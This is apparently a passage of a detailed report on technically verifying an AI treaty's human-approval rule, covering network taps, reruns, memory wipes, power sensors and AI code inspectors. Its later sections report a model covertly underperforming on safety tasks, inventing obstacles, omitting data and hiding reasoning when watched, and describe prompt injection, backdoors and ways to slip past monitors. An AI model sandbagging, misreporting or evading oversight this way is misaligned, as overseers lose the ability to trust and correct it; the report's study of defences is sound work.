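| Single TEE | Measured: 2.2 times the cost of an ordinary processor, 21.7 times that of a graphics chip | Available now | In commercial use; researchers have defeated it with physical access |
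| MIRI's three clusters | Target: the whole monitoring system costs under 10 percent, ideally under 1 percent, of the hardware it monitors | Target: weeks or months | Related parts tested separately; no complete prototype |
| Neutral datacenter | Still an open question | Estimate: a few years for the full scheme | A proposal based on existing confidential computing |

Cankaya's cost target reflects what governments and companies might accept, not suppliers' prices. At 1 percent, the target for a datacenter with $10 billion of hardware would be $100 million. That would have to pay for network monitors throughout the datacenter as well as the sealed environment, which might fill only three racks. Most of the equipment is already sold commercially, although the controllers may need custom FPGAs. The target of weeks or months covers deployment, and the parties to a treaty would also need time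 to negotiate who guards the equipment and how to investigate a disagreement.

Harack and colleagues think that work on building a neutral datacenter could begin immediately, but they know of no publicly available solution to its main security problems. Their estimate of a few years assumes that governments make a serious effort. Some supporting hardware, such as devices that make commitments to network traffic, might take only several months.

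## Showing that the inspected code is the code that runs

A correct "compliant" verdict on a clean copy of the scheduler shows only that one set of files obeys the human-approval rule. The datacenter could be running an altered scheduler, or the same one with different settings. There may also be a second datacenter the inspectors don't know about.

Roy Rinberg, who helped develop the auditor-in-a-box prototype, distinguishes two commitments that a verification scheme needs. A positive commitment shows that a particular process follows the rule, and a negative commitment shows that nobody is breaking the rule anywhere else. Automated checks on one process provide only a positive commitment. For a company, Rinberg would get the negative commitment from an independent evaluator with access to the company's systems, who would choose what to check and return regularly to confirm that the checks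 were still connected to the software in use. A state is unlikely to give a rival such broad access.

It is unclear how far cryptography could replace that access. The central question in *notes on software based compute usage verification* is whether the owner of an AI chip can prove that the chip does little besides one allowed computation. Even a small amount of other computation may be too much under the human-approval rule. In a datacenter with 10,000 chips, 1 percent of the capacity is 100 chips, which is more than enough for the brief training runs the rule covers.

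### From source code to activity

Before a computer runs source code, a compiler usually translates it into instructions for the chip. The inspected state could submit compliant source code but compile a different version, or use a compiler that secretly adds a way around the approval check. To prevent this, the sealed environment could compile the submitted code itself, with a compiler that both states have examined, and hash the resulting program. This works only if the same source code always produces exactly the same program. Many compilers and build tools break this condition by default, for example by writing the date into the file.

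The datacenter then has to load that program. Some chips start only software with an approved signature, and attestation can report what a machine has loaded, but both features depend on the chip's manufacturer. Attestation also covers only the moment of loading. The scheduler might later read a new settings file or accept an administrator's command to skip the approval check. The commitment therefore has to cover the settings and the list of valid signing keys, and the program must reject changes to them.

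Even a genuine scheduler can track only the jobs that pass through it. Someone who can log in to a machine directly may be able to start a training run without using the scheduler. The verifying state therefore also needs evidence of what the chips did.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem similarly. For declared work, a state has to show that its models and outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models, data and code have the required properties. It also has to account for all the computing in its known datacenters and show that it has no hidden datacenters. An AI inspector that reads code helps only with checking the properties of what the state has declared.

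### Recording what enters and leaves

A network tap copies or intercepts the data passing through a cable. Taps are common outside AI. For example, Frankfurt's stock exchange uses 60 devices to capture and timestamp its trading traffic, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Under a treaty, every data cable connecting a group of AI chips to the outside world would have a tap, which would send only hashes to the verifying state.

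Networks send data in small pieces called packets. The tap hashes groups of packets without distinguishing a chatbot's reply from part of a model or an administrator's command, which keeps the device simple. The inspected state stores the original data and writes a manifest, a list of what it claims each group of hashes represents. For example, it might list the hashes from a certain second as the reply to a particular request. The verifying state doesn't have to trust the manifest, because the sealed environment can check it later.

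*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) combines such a tap with a gateway that stops the inspected state from secretly sending out the results of hidden work. Each packet has a header, similar to the address on an envelope, and some header fields can hold almost any number. A cheating operator could hide messages in these fields, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers that neither state controls. To produce each random number, each state's device commits to a number before either reveals its own. The gateway then combines the two, writing a 1 wherever their binary digits differ and a 0 wherever they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule to limit messages hidden in their timing.

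Taps could also help enforce the human-approval rule directly. If the people who approve training runs work outside the datacenter, every signed approval has to enter through a tap. Both states record when each hash arrives, so the inspected state could not invent an approval after the run had started.

These taps mainly make it harder to get results out of the building. They don't stop hidden work inside it, so a secretly trained model could still be used there. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps between the chips, where training produces a lot of traffic. If the chips only answer customers' requests, the monitored group can be as small as a few hundred chips. For a training run, the group might have to be the entire cluster, or the taps would have to sample much faster internal connections.

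### Rerunning a sample

The verifying state can later ask for proof that the manifest is true. In MIRI's design, the check has five steps:

1. The verifying state chooses some hashes at random and sends the list into the sealed environment.
2. The inspected state supplies the original data, the matching manifest entries and the technical details needed to repeat the work.
3. The computers in the sealed environment hash the data and compare the results with the hashes from the tap.
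4. They rerun the work. If the manifest lists a reply to a customer, they give the same model the same request and compare the new reply with the recorded one.
5. An AI inspector or a simpler program decides whether the rules allowed that work, and only the agreed result leaves.

If data is missing or altered, the inspected state has failed the check. A rerun that gives a different result is harder to interpret, because the state may have lied about the work, recorded a technical detail wrongly or had a faulty machine. The number of random samples can be small, because the chance of finding widespread cheating depends on that number and not on the size of the datacenter.

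The two states can also use better software to recheck old records, so a cheat would have to fool both the current AI inspector and any later one the states might use while the records still exist.

### Why identical work gives different numbers

AI chips round their results constantly, and the order of calculations affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they do billions of additions for each word and split them among thousands of small processors.

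The order of the additions can depend on how busy the datacenter is. Chips usually handle several requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes. The same question could therefore produce slightly different numbers, and occasionally a different word, at busy and quiet times.

*Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports measurements for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results. Changing the batch size altered the results by about 0.0000001 with 32-bit numbers and about 0.0001 with 16-bit numbers. With one compressed format, the results differed by up to 0.03, depending on the other inputs in the batch.

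One solution is to accept any result that is close enough, but a cheat can then hide information in the permitted differences, for instance by choosing between two words that both pass the check. Cankaya and colleagues use results from a 2025 paper by Rinberg, Karvonen and others to estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still leak this way. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day, so smuggling out the same model that way would take millions of years.

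### Does the whole fleet have to match?

An operator could object that nobody can make an entire fleet of AI chips give reproducible results. Large datacenters contain several generations of chips, engineers update the software often, and batch sizes change from moment to moment. Forcing every machine to add numbers in the same order can also slow down computation. One method that gives the same result for every batch size reduced output by about 20 percent, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports a much smaller loss for its own version.

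The inspected state's machines don't have to match each other, as long as the state records how each one did its work so that someone else can repeat it. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested this with ordinary settings in two widely used programs for running language models. The results matched to the last bit when the chip type, model weights, division of work, software versions and batch size stayed the same.

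Different chips of the same type gave identical results, but a major software update shifted the model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent, so the records have to include the software version. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per calculation step.

The checker doesn't need the same hardware either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. In one test with 4,000 tokens of text, all 71 million intermediate values matched exactly. If an operator gave false details about the chip or the batch size, the numbers would often fail to match, so the rounding can also expose a false record.

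This would be cheap for a state. Cankaya estimates that rerunning 3,200 randomly chosen requests a day would take about three server processors for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, or at least 30 after allowing for the slower imitation.

Some computations can't be repeated exactly because the software lets different parts of a chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish, which varies unpredictably from run to run. Cankaya found this only with certain compressed models, and the inspected state could avoid that software. All the experiments used Nvidia chips, and they tested only finished models, not training, where this kind of addition is more common. Repeatable training methods exist, and Cankaya says leading developers already prefer them, but nobody has yet shown that the same records are enough to repeat a large training run exactly.

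Reruns of ordinary work are still useful for the human-approval rule. If a state declares that 1,000 chips spent the day answering customers, reruns can confirm that the answers are genuine. But the chips could have finished early and used the remaining time for training.

### Testing for spare capacity

The verifying state could look for this spare time by adding up how long the declared work should have taken. It could also test whether the machines had free memory, since a training run needs memory to hold its model and intermediate results.

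In a memory challenge, the verifying state gives a machine random data to store, then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments and times the answers. A machine that has moved the data elsewhere to make room for hidden work should answer late. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) keep a block of random data in a graphics chip's fast memory while the chip does other work, and query it at random intervals of up to two minutes. They also time how long the chip takes to solve puzzles. On an Nvidia T4, an older chip, the puzzles took longer when a language model was running, and longer still with a bigger model. The paper treats such delays as signs of activity and does not claim that they prove what a chip is doing.

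A memory wipe goes further by filling the whole machine with random data. If the machine can return any piece on demand, it has no room left for anything else. *Memory Wipes* describes the first experiments by Amodo, an engineering company. Sending so much data over a network would be slow, so the machine generates it from a short random number, calculating each value by hashing earlier ones. A cheat might keep only the short number and recalculate each value when asked, so the time limit has to be too short for that. In Amodo's test, the processor could calculate about 41,000 hashes within the one-millisecond limit, so the engineers used only values that would take at least 65,536 hashes to recalculate.

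Amodo first tried filling the memory of a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and filled more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes. It then ran tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and used the results to estimate that filling the memory of one unit of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Amodo had to correct its first published times because the original calculation left out part of the security requirement.

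Disks are a bigger obstacle. A drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 over a full terabyte, and Amodo estimates that wiping a GB200 unit with its disks could take more than 24 hours. A weekly wipe that long would take up about a seventh of a datacenter's working time, whereas 43 minutes a week would take up less than half a percent. All the storage has to be full at the same moment, or the operator could move hidden files from one device to another. Even network switches contain some memory that nobody has yet worked out how to wipe.

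Regular wipes, combined with taps, would make long secret training runs difficult. If wipes were weekly, a three-week run would lose its half-trained model at each wipe unless the operator could get a copy out of the building and back in. A two-day run could still finish between wipes.

Inspectors could also check what a chip is running by measuring the current it draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current with a sensor clipped to the power supply of one H200 GPU. A detector trained only on permitted work raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Inspectors could then compare each episode of training with the list of approved runs.

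Earlier detectors learned from examples of forbidden work, so they were less reliable against disguises missing from those examples. One identified training with 98 percent accuracy in normal conditions but caught only 43 percent of one disguised type. Kimpson's method avoids this problem but needs a recording that contains only permitted work. When about 90 seconds of training got into the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level, the detector missed one kind of hidden training completely. It still detected undisguised training, so a test using only undisguised training would not have revealed the problem.

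The experiment used one chip and a very small model, and the operator did not adapt its tricks to the detector. At the same false alarm rate per chip, a datacenter with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day.

### Datacenters that nobody declared

Taps and sensors can't monitor a building that the inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, three that use technical devices and three that depend on people. The table shows how each layer would apply to the human-approval rule and lists the weaknesses Baker and colleagues identify.

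| Layer | Possible use under the human-approval rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Keep a log of the programs each chip ran | States may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with the declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Show computing that the declared jobs do not explain | The analysis probably needs separate trusted computers |
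| Whistleblower programs | Reveal that staff gave an AI agent a signing key | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Expose contradictions about who approved a run | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Find secret sites through spies, hacking or intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. But they expect states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that depend on people are available sooner. They may also be the only ones that can show whether a human considered a request, since a tap records a valid signature the same way whether a person or an AI agent used the key.

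A search for hidden sites could begin with records of chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They consider only methods that could be ready in about a year, and suggest these could also help monitor future international agreements. Export records would not cover chips that a country makes for itself, so a treaty would also need records from that country's factories.

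Small errors in those records could hide a large site. If a country has a million AI chips and its records are wrong by 1 percent, 10,000 chips could be missing, enough to match one of the largest training runs of 2024 in about four months.

A site of that size would be hard to hide completely. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips can draw about 7 megawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment, so investigators could look for unexplained power use, new electricity lines and cooling equipment. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, which are less robust, only as a supplement to the six layers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses 10,000 H100 chips, or their equivalent, as a scale at which outsiders can detect a hidden facility, but acknowledges that this figure comes from a single analysis. That analysis does not establish the smallest site that could be found, and researchers have done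 little work on states that actively try to hide one.

The human-approval rule makes the problem much harder. Forty H100 chips draw about 28 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars, and would fit in an ordinary office building. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A short unapproved run on a few dozen undeclared chips would probably go unnoticed unless a whistleblower or a spy reported it. The two states could apply the rule only to runs above a certain size. That would make the rule easier to verify, but it would permit the small modifications they also wanted to control.

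### From designs to working systems

In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that about 40 people at a Berkeley workshop reached a rough consensus on what to build for datacenters that states declare. The inspected state would declare its work, and the verifying state would check it with devices outside the chips and a separate computer cluster with tightly limited output. Cankaya describes the field as still tiny and short of people and money.

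Nobody has tested the full chain from source code to observed activity. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their network gateway in a few months, but so far they have only simulated part of it in software. Their design assumes that nothing can leave the datacenter by another route, such as radio signals or the power lines, even though the inspected state controls the building.

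Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology, plans an 18-month project in which one team will build verification systems and another will try to break them. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites a review by Amodo that ranks this kind of testing among the least developed parts of the field. The first system will check each server's built-in software before the server starts, sign its power readings and restrict its network traffic. It will also use trusted execution environments to confirm which model is loaded, so rival states would still have to decide whether to trust the chips.

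## Whether the AI inspector judges correctly and honestly

Seals, taps and signatures can show that the agreed AI inspector read the agreed files. The verdict still depends on how well the inspector understands code and whether it does the work properly. The closest thing to a test of a one-bit inspector is Rowstron's experiment, in which an AI model audited the published code of 21 computer science papers. The model did well on clear questions and less well on vague ones, but the experiment didn't include any attempts to fool it.

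### Twenty-one codebases and five questions

The papers appeared between 2019 and 2025, mostly at leading conferences on computer systems, and each codebase took up between 3 and 26 megabytes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro acted as the inspector. For each codebase, the system had to answer five questions:

1. Does the code implement what the paper describes?
2. Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code?
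3. Does the code seem complete, would it compile, and is there evidence that somebody has tested it?
4. Would an average programmer call it production quality or a good prototype?
5. Does it implement all its cryptographic functions correctly?

Each audit lasted 20 to 85 minutes. At the end, the verifier's AI used the inspector's replies to give a one-word answer to each question.

Rowstron expected "yes" to the first two questions every time, since these were published papers with their own code. He got it in 37 of 42 cases, and when he looked into the five exceptions himself, the inspector seemed to be right. The code for one system, StreamBox, lacked the main parts that the paper describes. For another, a cloud computing scheduler called ALPS, the inspector found the code that decides the order of jobs, but not the operating system changes that would put those decisions into effect. A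 treaty inspector would have to notice the same kind of gap, because an approval check does nothing if the rest of the software doesn't use its result.

The inspector also reported that Rowstron's own code lacked the limits on the number of questions described in an early draft of his paper, and he had not yet programmed them. He found the inspector accurate enough to use for checking his code against his paper.

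As a control, Rowstron repeated the audits with a wrong paper, chosen at random from the other 20. All 42 answers to the first two questions were now "no", so the inspector was not approving everything. But this test was easy because the papers described unrelated systems, whereas a scheduler that breaks the human-approval rule may differ from a compliant one by a single line. The sample is also small. Even if the 42 answers were independent, the true error rate could be as high as 7 percent (at 95 percent confidence), and they were not independent, because they came in pairs about the same code.

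The last three questions do not mention the paper, so their answers should have stayed the same, but 18 of 63 (29 percent) changed. Rowstron gives the share as less than 20 percent, which fits only if the total includes the first two questions. He thinks the changed verdicts were borderline. That is plausible for the question about production quality, where four answers changed, but less convincing for the one about cryptography, where eight changed, because that question is much more a matter of fact. For five codebases, the cryptography answer switched between "yes" and "no". One of them was VeriSMo, a security module that its developers had verified mathematically.

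Rowstron then gave a coding tool, Gemini CLI, full access to the code, the papers and the first set of verdicts. The tool's assessment differed from the inspector's on 11 of the 105 verdicts, all on the last three questions. In three of these cases, the one-word answers matched and only the reasons differed. For a program called bpftime, for example, the inspector mistook Python for the main language and missed a large set of C++ tests, an error that a compliance bit would have hidden. In three other cases, the inspector had reported faulty cryptography in code where the tool found no cryptography.

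StreamBox shows a drawback of making the inspector forget each question before the next. The inspector found that the main parts of the code were missing, then judged the same code complete because it had no memory of that finding. The coding tool, which saw all the questions together, reported that the source files were empty skeletons.

The tool's agreement with the other 94 verdicts is only weak evidence that those verdicts were right, because the tool ran the same AI model, had seen the first verdicts, and needed hints from a person. Rowstron did not check every statement by hand.

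The experiment also used a simulated TEE and a model running remotely on Google's computers, so it does not show how well a model that fits inside a real sealed environment would do. All 21 codebases were public, so the model may have seen some of the code during training, and none was written to deceive an inspector.

### What newer models can find

Models have improved quickly at this kind of work. In the network-coloring test from January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues used a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was right only 35 percent of the time. Its approvals were correct in 83 percent of cases, but it approved only 14 percent of the valid colorings. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the colorings were valid, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right about twice as often.

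The prompt may have caused some of the errors. Its instructions number the colors from 1 to 3, but its example uses 0, 1 and 2, so a model that followed the instructions literally could have rejected valid colorings. A similar inconsistency in an inspection plan could lead an AI inspector to report a compliant state as a violator.

By spring 2026, models were finding serious flaws in Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes fixing 271 security flaws found by an Anthropic model, 180 of which Mozilla rated high severity. One flaw that Mozilla found with this and other models was 15 years old and appeared only when rare conditions in distant parts of the browser coincided. An inspector would need the same skill to follow an approval check from the scheduler through several other programs.

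Mozilla's earlier AI code audits used models such as GPT-4 that only read the code, and Mozilla gave up on expanding them because there were too many false alarms. The newer system writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw and drops the ones it can't reproduce. This lets Mozilla use a very aggressive prompt, which essentially tells the model that a certain part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test. Without the test, such a prompt would encourage the model to invent a bug.

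Rowstron's inspector only reads the code, although he suggests that it could also run it inside a TEE. To test the human-approval rule, the TEE could contain a small imitation of the datacenter, where the inspector would try to start a training job without a signature. If the job starts, the violation is hard to dispute. If every attempt fails, the inspector may still have missed a way around the rule, just as Mozilla doesn't think it has found all the flaws in Firefox after hundreds of fixes.

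Results may well be worse on an AI developer's private code. Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* says that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as widely used open-source software. It also cites researchers who found that models able to detect nearly every real bug tend to report convincing but imaginary ones in already repaired code. Anthropic turned to unknown flaws for its own testing largely because it is hard to tell whether a model discovered a known flaw or remembered it. Columbia DAPLab, a university research group, dealt with the same problem by having experts spend more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs for its tests.

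Deliberately hidden flaws are closer to what a treaty inspector would face. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports a test in which engineers added backdoors to real network software, such as web servers, and asked AI agents to find them using only the compiled programs, without the source code. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each found 49 percent of the backdoors. Gemini also wrongly flagged 17 percent of the clean programs. A version of GPT-5.2 found 46 percent of the backdoors and wrongly flagged no clean programs.

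Quesma was surprised that the agents did this well but did not consider the method ready for production use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, scored only 21 percent, and the newest models in the test date from early 2026, so current models would probably score higher. A treaty inspector would also have the source code, which makes backdoors easier to find. But a method that misses a large share of planted backdoors could not justify a confident verdict of "compliant".

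### What reading code cannot settle

Better models will not remove all the uncertainty. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it will finish running. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to almost any question about what programs do.

Applied to the human-approval rule, the argument starts by assuming a perfect checker that can always tell whether a program would start an unapproved training run. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, starts an unapproved run if the result is "compliant", and does nothing if the result is "not compliant". The checker is wrong in both cases, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

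Nobody would write a real scheduler like that. The theorem rules out a method that gives a correct yes or no for every program, but it doesn't stop an inspector from judging a particular program correctly. The inspector therefore needs to be able to give up on some programs. If the states count those as not compliant, as they might with any uncertain answer, developers will have a reason to keep the software around the scheduler simple. The same rule would cover programs that download instructions and run them, since nobody can tell from the files what such a program will do.

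Vague rules cause a different problem. Shumailov and colleagues doubt that anyone could fully prove such a system correct, because ordinary language often does not correspond to one exact function. The human-approval rule, for example, has many borderline cases. A manager might approve a hundred requests an hour without reading them, a committee might sign a standing approval for every run below a certain size, or a person might approve a ten-day run that an AI agent then extends to twelve. Two lawyers could easily disagree about these cases, so it is unsurprising that a model gave different answers when asked twice about "good prototype quality".

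Rowstron suggests asking for probabilities instead of one-word verdicts. The sealed environment could also run the inspector 20 times and release "compliant" only if at least 19 runs agree. This would make the verdict more stable, but it could still rest on a reading of the rule that one state never accepted. Writing the borderline cases into the inspection plan, with the agreed answers, would be better.

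Some facts are not in the files an inspector receives. When Rowstron's inspector examined the code for a system called Sarathi-Serve, it reported no good evidence that the paper's results came from that code, because the experiment scripts and data were missing. The paper mentions a separate version of the code for reproducing the results, which the inspector had apparently not received. The inspector may therefore have been wrong about the research, even though its answer was right about the files it had.

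Similarly, the files behind an approval check can list the valid keys but can't show who knows the passwords. Other records can't show that either, but they can fill some other gaps. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* mentions an inspector by Hausenloy and Li that uses Claude to read a computer's power, memory and temperature records and judge whether the computer is training a model.

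### Proofs that a small program can check

When the states can define a rule exactly, the AI can write a mathematical proof that the code obeys it. A small conventional program can then check the proof, so nobody has to rely on the AI's judgment.

Take the rule that the scheduler never starts a training job without a valid signature for that same job. A simple scheduler might keep a variable called `approved`, which is false at the beginning. When a valid signature arrives for the next job in the queue, the scheduler sets `approved` to true, and it starts a job only when `approved` is true. To prove that this works, the AI looks for a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step keeps true. Mathematicians call this an invariant. A natural candidate is:

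> If `approved` is true, somebody has signed the next job.

At the start, `approved` is false, so the statement holds. It still holds after a signature arrives. But when the scheduler starts the signed job, `approved` stays true, and the next job may have no signature. The proof fails at this step and reveals a real bug, since one signature lets every later job through. If the programmer makes the scheduler reset `approved` to false whenever it starts a job, every step preserves the statement. The proof then covers every possible sequence of jobs, including ones no tester would think to try.

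The checker confirms that each line of the proof follows from earlier ones under a fixed set of rules. The core of some checkers is only a few hundred lines of code, so each state could write its own checker.

The AI that writes the proof does not have to be trustworthy, because a faulty proof would fail the check. This holds even if a hidden instruction in the code confuses the AI or a foreign government has tampered with the AI. At worst, an unreliable AI would fail to find a proof of something true. The inspected state could even write the proof itself, using its own best model, which already has access to the code.

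AI systems can now write demanding mathematical proofs for such checkers. Proofs about software usually need less ingenuity than proofs in pure mathematics, but they are much longer. A proof about the scheduler has to cover the libraries it uses, the compiler and the operating system, or assume that they work.

A correct proof can also fail to address the relevant question. Rowstron used two established tools to prove properties of his own protocol. He proved, for example, that if the audited party slips misleading text into an audit and gets a clean verdict, that text will appear in the signed record. This doesn't prove that the inspector will resist the text. Similarly, a proof about the scheduler does not cover training that bypasses it.

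The inspected state could reduce this risk by building its datacenter so that the chips accept work from only one small program. The proof would then have to cover that program and show that no other route to the chips exists. Verification would still require an AI inspector for the vaguer task of judging whether jobs that enter as ordinary work are really training.

### Code written to mislead the inspector

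A state that wants to hide a bypass can practice, which Quesma's engineers may not have done. If it has a copy of the inspector, it can test several disguises privately and submit one that works. If the inspector has a 49 percent chance of catching each disguise, independently of the others, the chance that it would catch all of ten disguises is less than 0.1 percent. Average benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how the inspector would do against a state that has rehearsed.

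A planted bypass may also look like an honest mistake. The Firefox flaws show that serious errors can survive for 15 years in code that anyone can read. An inspector might find such an error in a scheduler and be unable to tell whether someone planted it. It doesn't need to know this to report the compliance bit, as long as the states agree that an accidental bypass also counts as a violation.

Prompt injection is a more direct attack because the hidden text targets the inspector. The signed record preserves evidence of the attack but doesn't stop it, so Rowstron suggests that the verifying party could also ask the inspector whether the files contain any sign of prompt injection. An inspector that the hidden text has already manipulated may answer "no", so a separate copy of the inspector or an ordinary search program should make that check first.

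Newer models seem harder to fool. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra more resistant to prompt injection than its predecessor. But *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists the robustness of AI inspectors among the open research questions, along with whether inspectors will benefit from the same progress that makes the monitored systems more capable.

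The sealed environment could also strip out comments and replace the names of variables and functions with neutral labels before the inspector reads the code. That would remove many of the places where a programmer could address the model in plain language, but also useful clues about what the code is for. One copy of the inspector could therefore read the original code while another reads the stripped version, and a disagreement between them could count as a failed inspection.

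### An inspector that holds back

Changing names and comments can affect a model even when they contain no instructions. The evidence comes from OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). OpenAI's staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra, while doing safety research, abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles.

To test this, the researchers prepared pairs of coding tasks. The code in each pair was technically identical, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10 percent of the hidden grading items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capabilities version, according to results the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms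 on Safety Research Tasks*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

According to IT之家, most of the gap, 4.7 percentage points, remained after the researchers removed open refusals and cases where the model's written reasoning revealed a decision to hold back. It shrank to 0.75 points only when they also removed every case in which the reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI's monitoring systems had not flagged the behavior in most of the sessions that first worried the staff.

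This matters for a treaty because an inspection under the human-approval rule looks a lot like safety work, and the inspected state chooses the names and comments in its code. When OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by half, and a treaty prompt would almost certainly contain such an instruction. IT之家 describes a case in which Astra left out part of the data a researcher had asked for and decided not to mention it. An inspector that skipped files in the same way would still produce a normal-looking compliance bit.

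The result may not apply to code review. The tasks were research projects, some of which involved training models to evade monitoring, and a model might have fewer doubts about reviewing code. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research strategically and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, but it did not establish the exact cause. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Nobody had intended this, so states can't rule out such behavior just because they trust the developer.

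Ordinary software could at least confirm that the inspector opened every file and completed every step in the plan. A better check would be for the sealed environment to make several copies of the submitted code, insert a known bypass into some, and run the inspector on all of them. If it missed the planted bypasses, its verdict on the original would not count. This would catch an inspector that is careless throughout, but not one that can recognize the altered copies.

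Reading the model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable safeguard. Financial Express reports that in OpenAI's tests, Astra followed instructions to alter its visible reasoning in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra seems more likely to hide incriminating information when it infers that someone may be watching. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to the OpenAI document that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If an inspector can tell a test from a real inspection, months of testing at home may be a poor guide to what it will do under the treaty. The states would have to make tests and inspections look the same, including the prompt and the format of the files.

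### Hidden loyalties and accidental triggers

Someone could also train an inspector to have a hidden loyalty, which is a secret tendency to favor a particular person, company or country. Such a model might judge every codebase fairly except those of the state that trained it. Shumailov and colleagues assume in their proposal that someone has already checked the model for known backdoors. In its design, MIRI treats backdoor detection as an unsolved problem and asks whether frequent random probing could at least deter states from planting backdoors.

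Even an honestly trained model may have weaknesses that work like backdoors. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) found that many models that process code contain unintended triggers, patterns in the input that reliably push the model toward a wrong answer. The problem was worse in models that judge or search code, including those that look for defects, than in models that summarize or repair it. An attacker could use such a pattern to get flawed code past a defect detector.

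The larger models in the study, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, were about as vulnerable as the small ones, at least when summarizing code. This suggests that size alone does not protect a model, though all the models tested are much weaker than the one a treaty would use, so the result may not carry over. Any state that had the inspector's weights could search for these triggers the same way researchers do.

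### Open, secret or several inspectors

If two states adopt an open-weight inspector, each can search it for backdoors, test it at home and rerun it to confirm a verdict. But each can also prepare attacks on it, which is why Shumailov and colleagues warn that an open model, the seemingly obvious choice, may not be the best one.

A secret inspector would be harder to rehearse against. The verifying state could supply the model, and the inspected state might accept this because only one bit can leave the sealed environment. But the inspected state couldn't tell whether the model was honest, because a model built to accuse it falsely would look the same from outside as one that had found a violation.

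The verifying state could keep its model secret until after the verdict. It would give the inspected state a hash of the model before that state submits any code. Once the model is revealed, the inspected state could run it on the same files to confirm the answer, and look for signs of tampering. Each model would be useful for only one inspection, so the verifying state would probably start from an open model and retrain it slightly each time, but attacks on the original might still work on the retrained version.

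Choosing the inspector by lot is simpler. The states approve ten open models in advance and pick one at random only after the inspected state has committed to its code. A state that wanted to cheat would have to fool all ten models or risk drawing one it couldn't fool. If the models are not equally capable, random choice somewhat lowers the expected quality of the inspection.

A majority vote among five inspectors from different countries would not only make tampering harder but also reduce ordinary errors, provided the models make them independently. If each is wrong 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least three of five are wrong together is

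10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9 percent. Now suppose that each model is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but half of those errors come from a blind spot that all five share. On 5 percent of the codebases they all fail together, and the majority is wrong about 5.1 percent of the time, six times as often. Against a state that has found the blind spot, the vote offers no protection at all.

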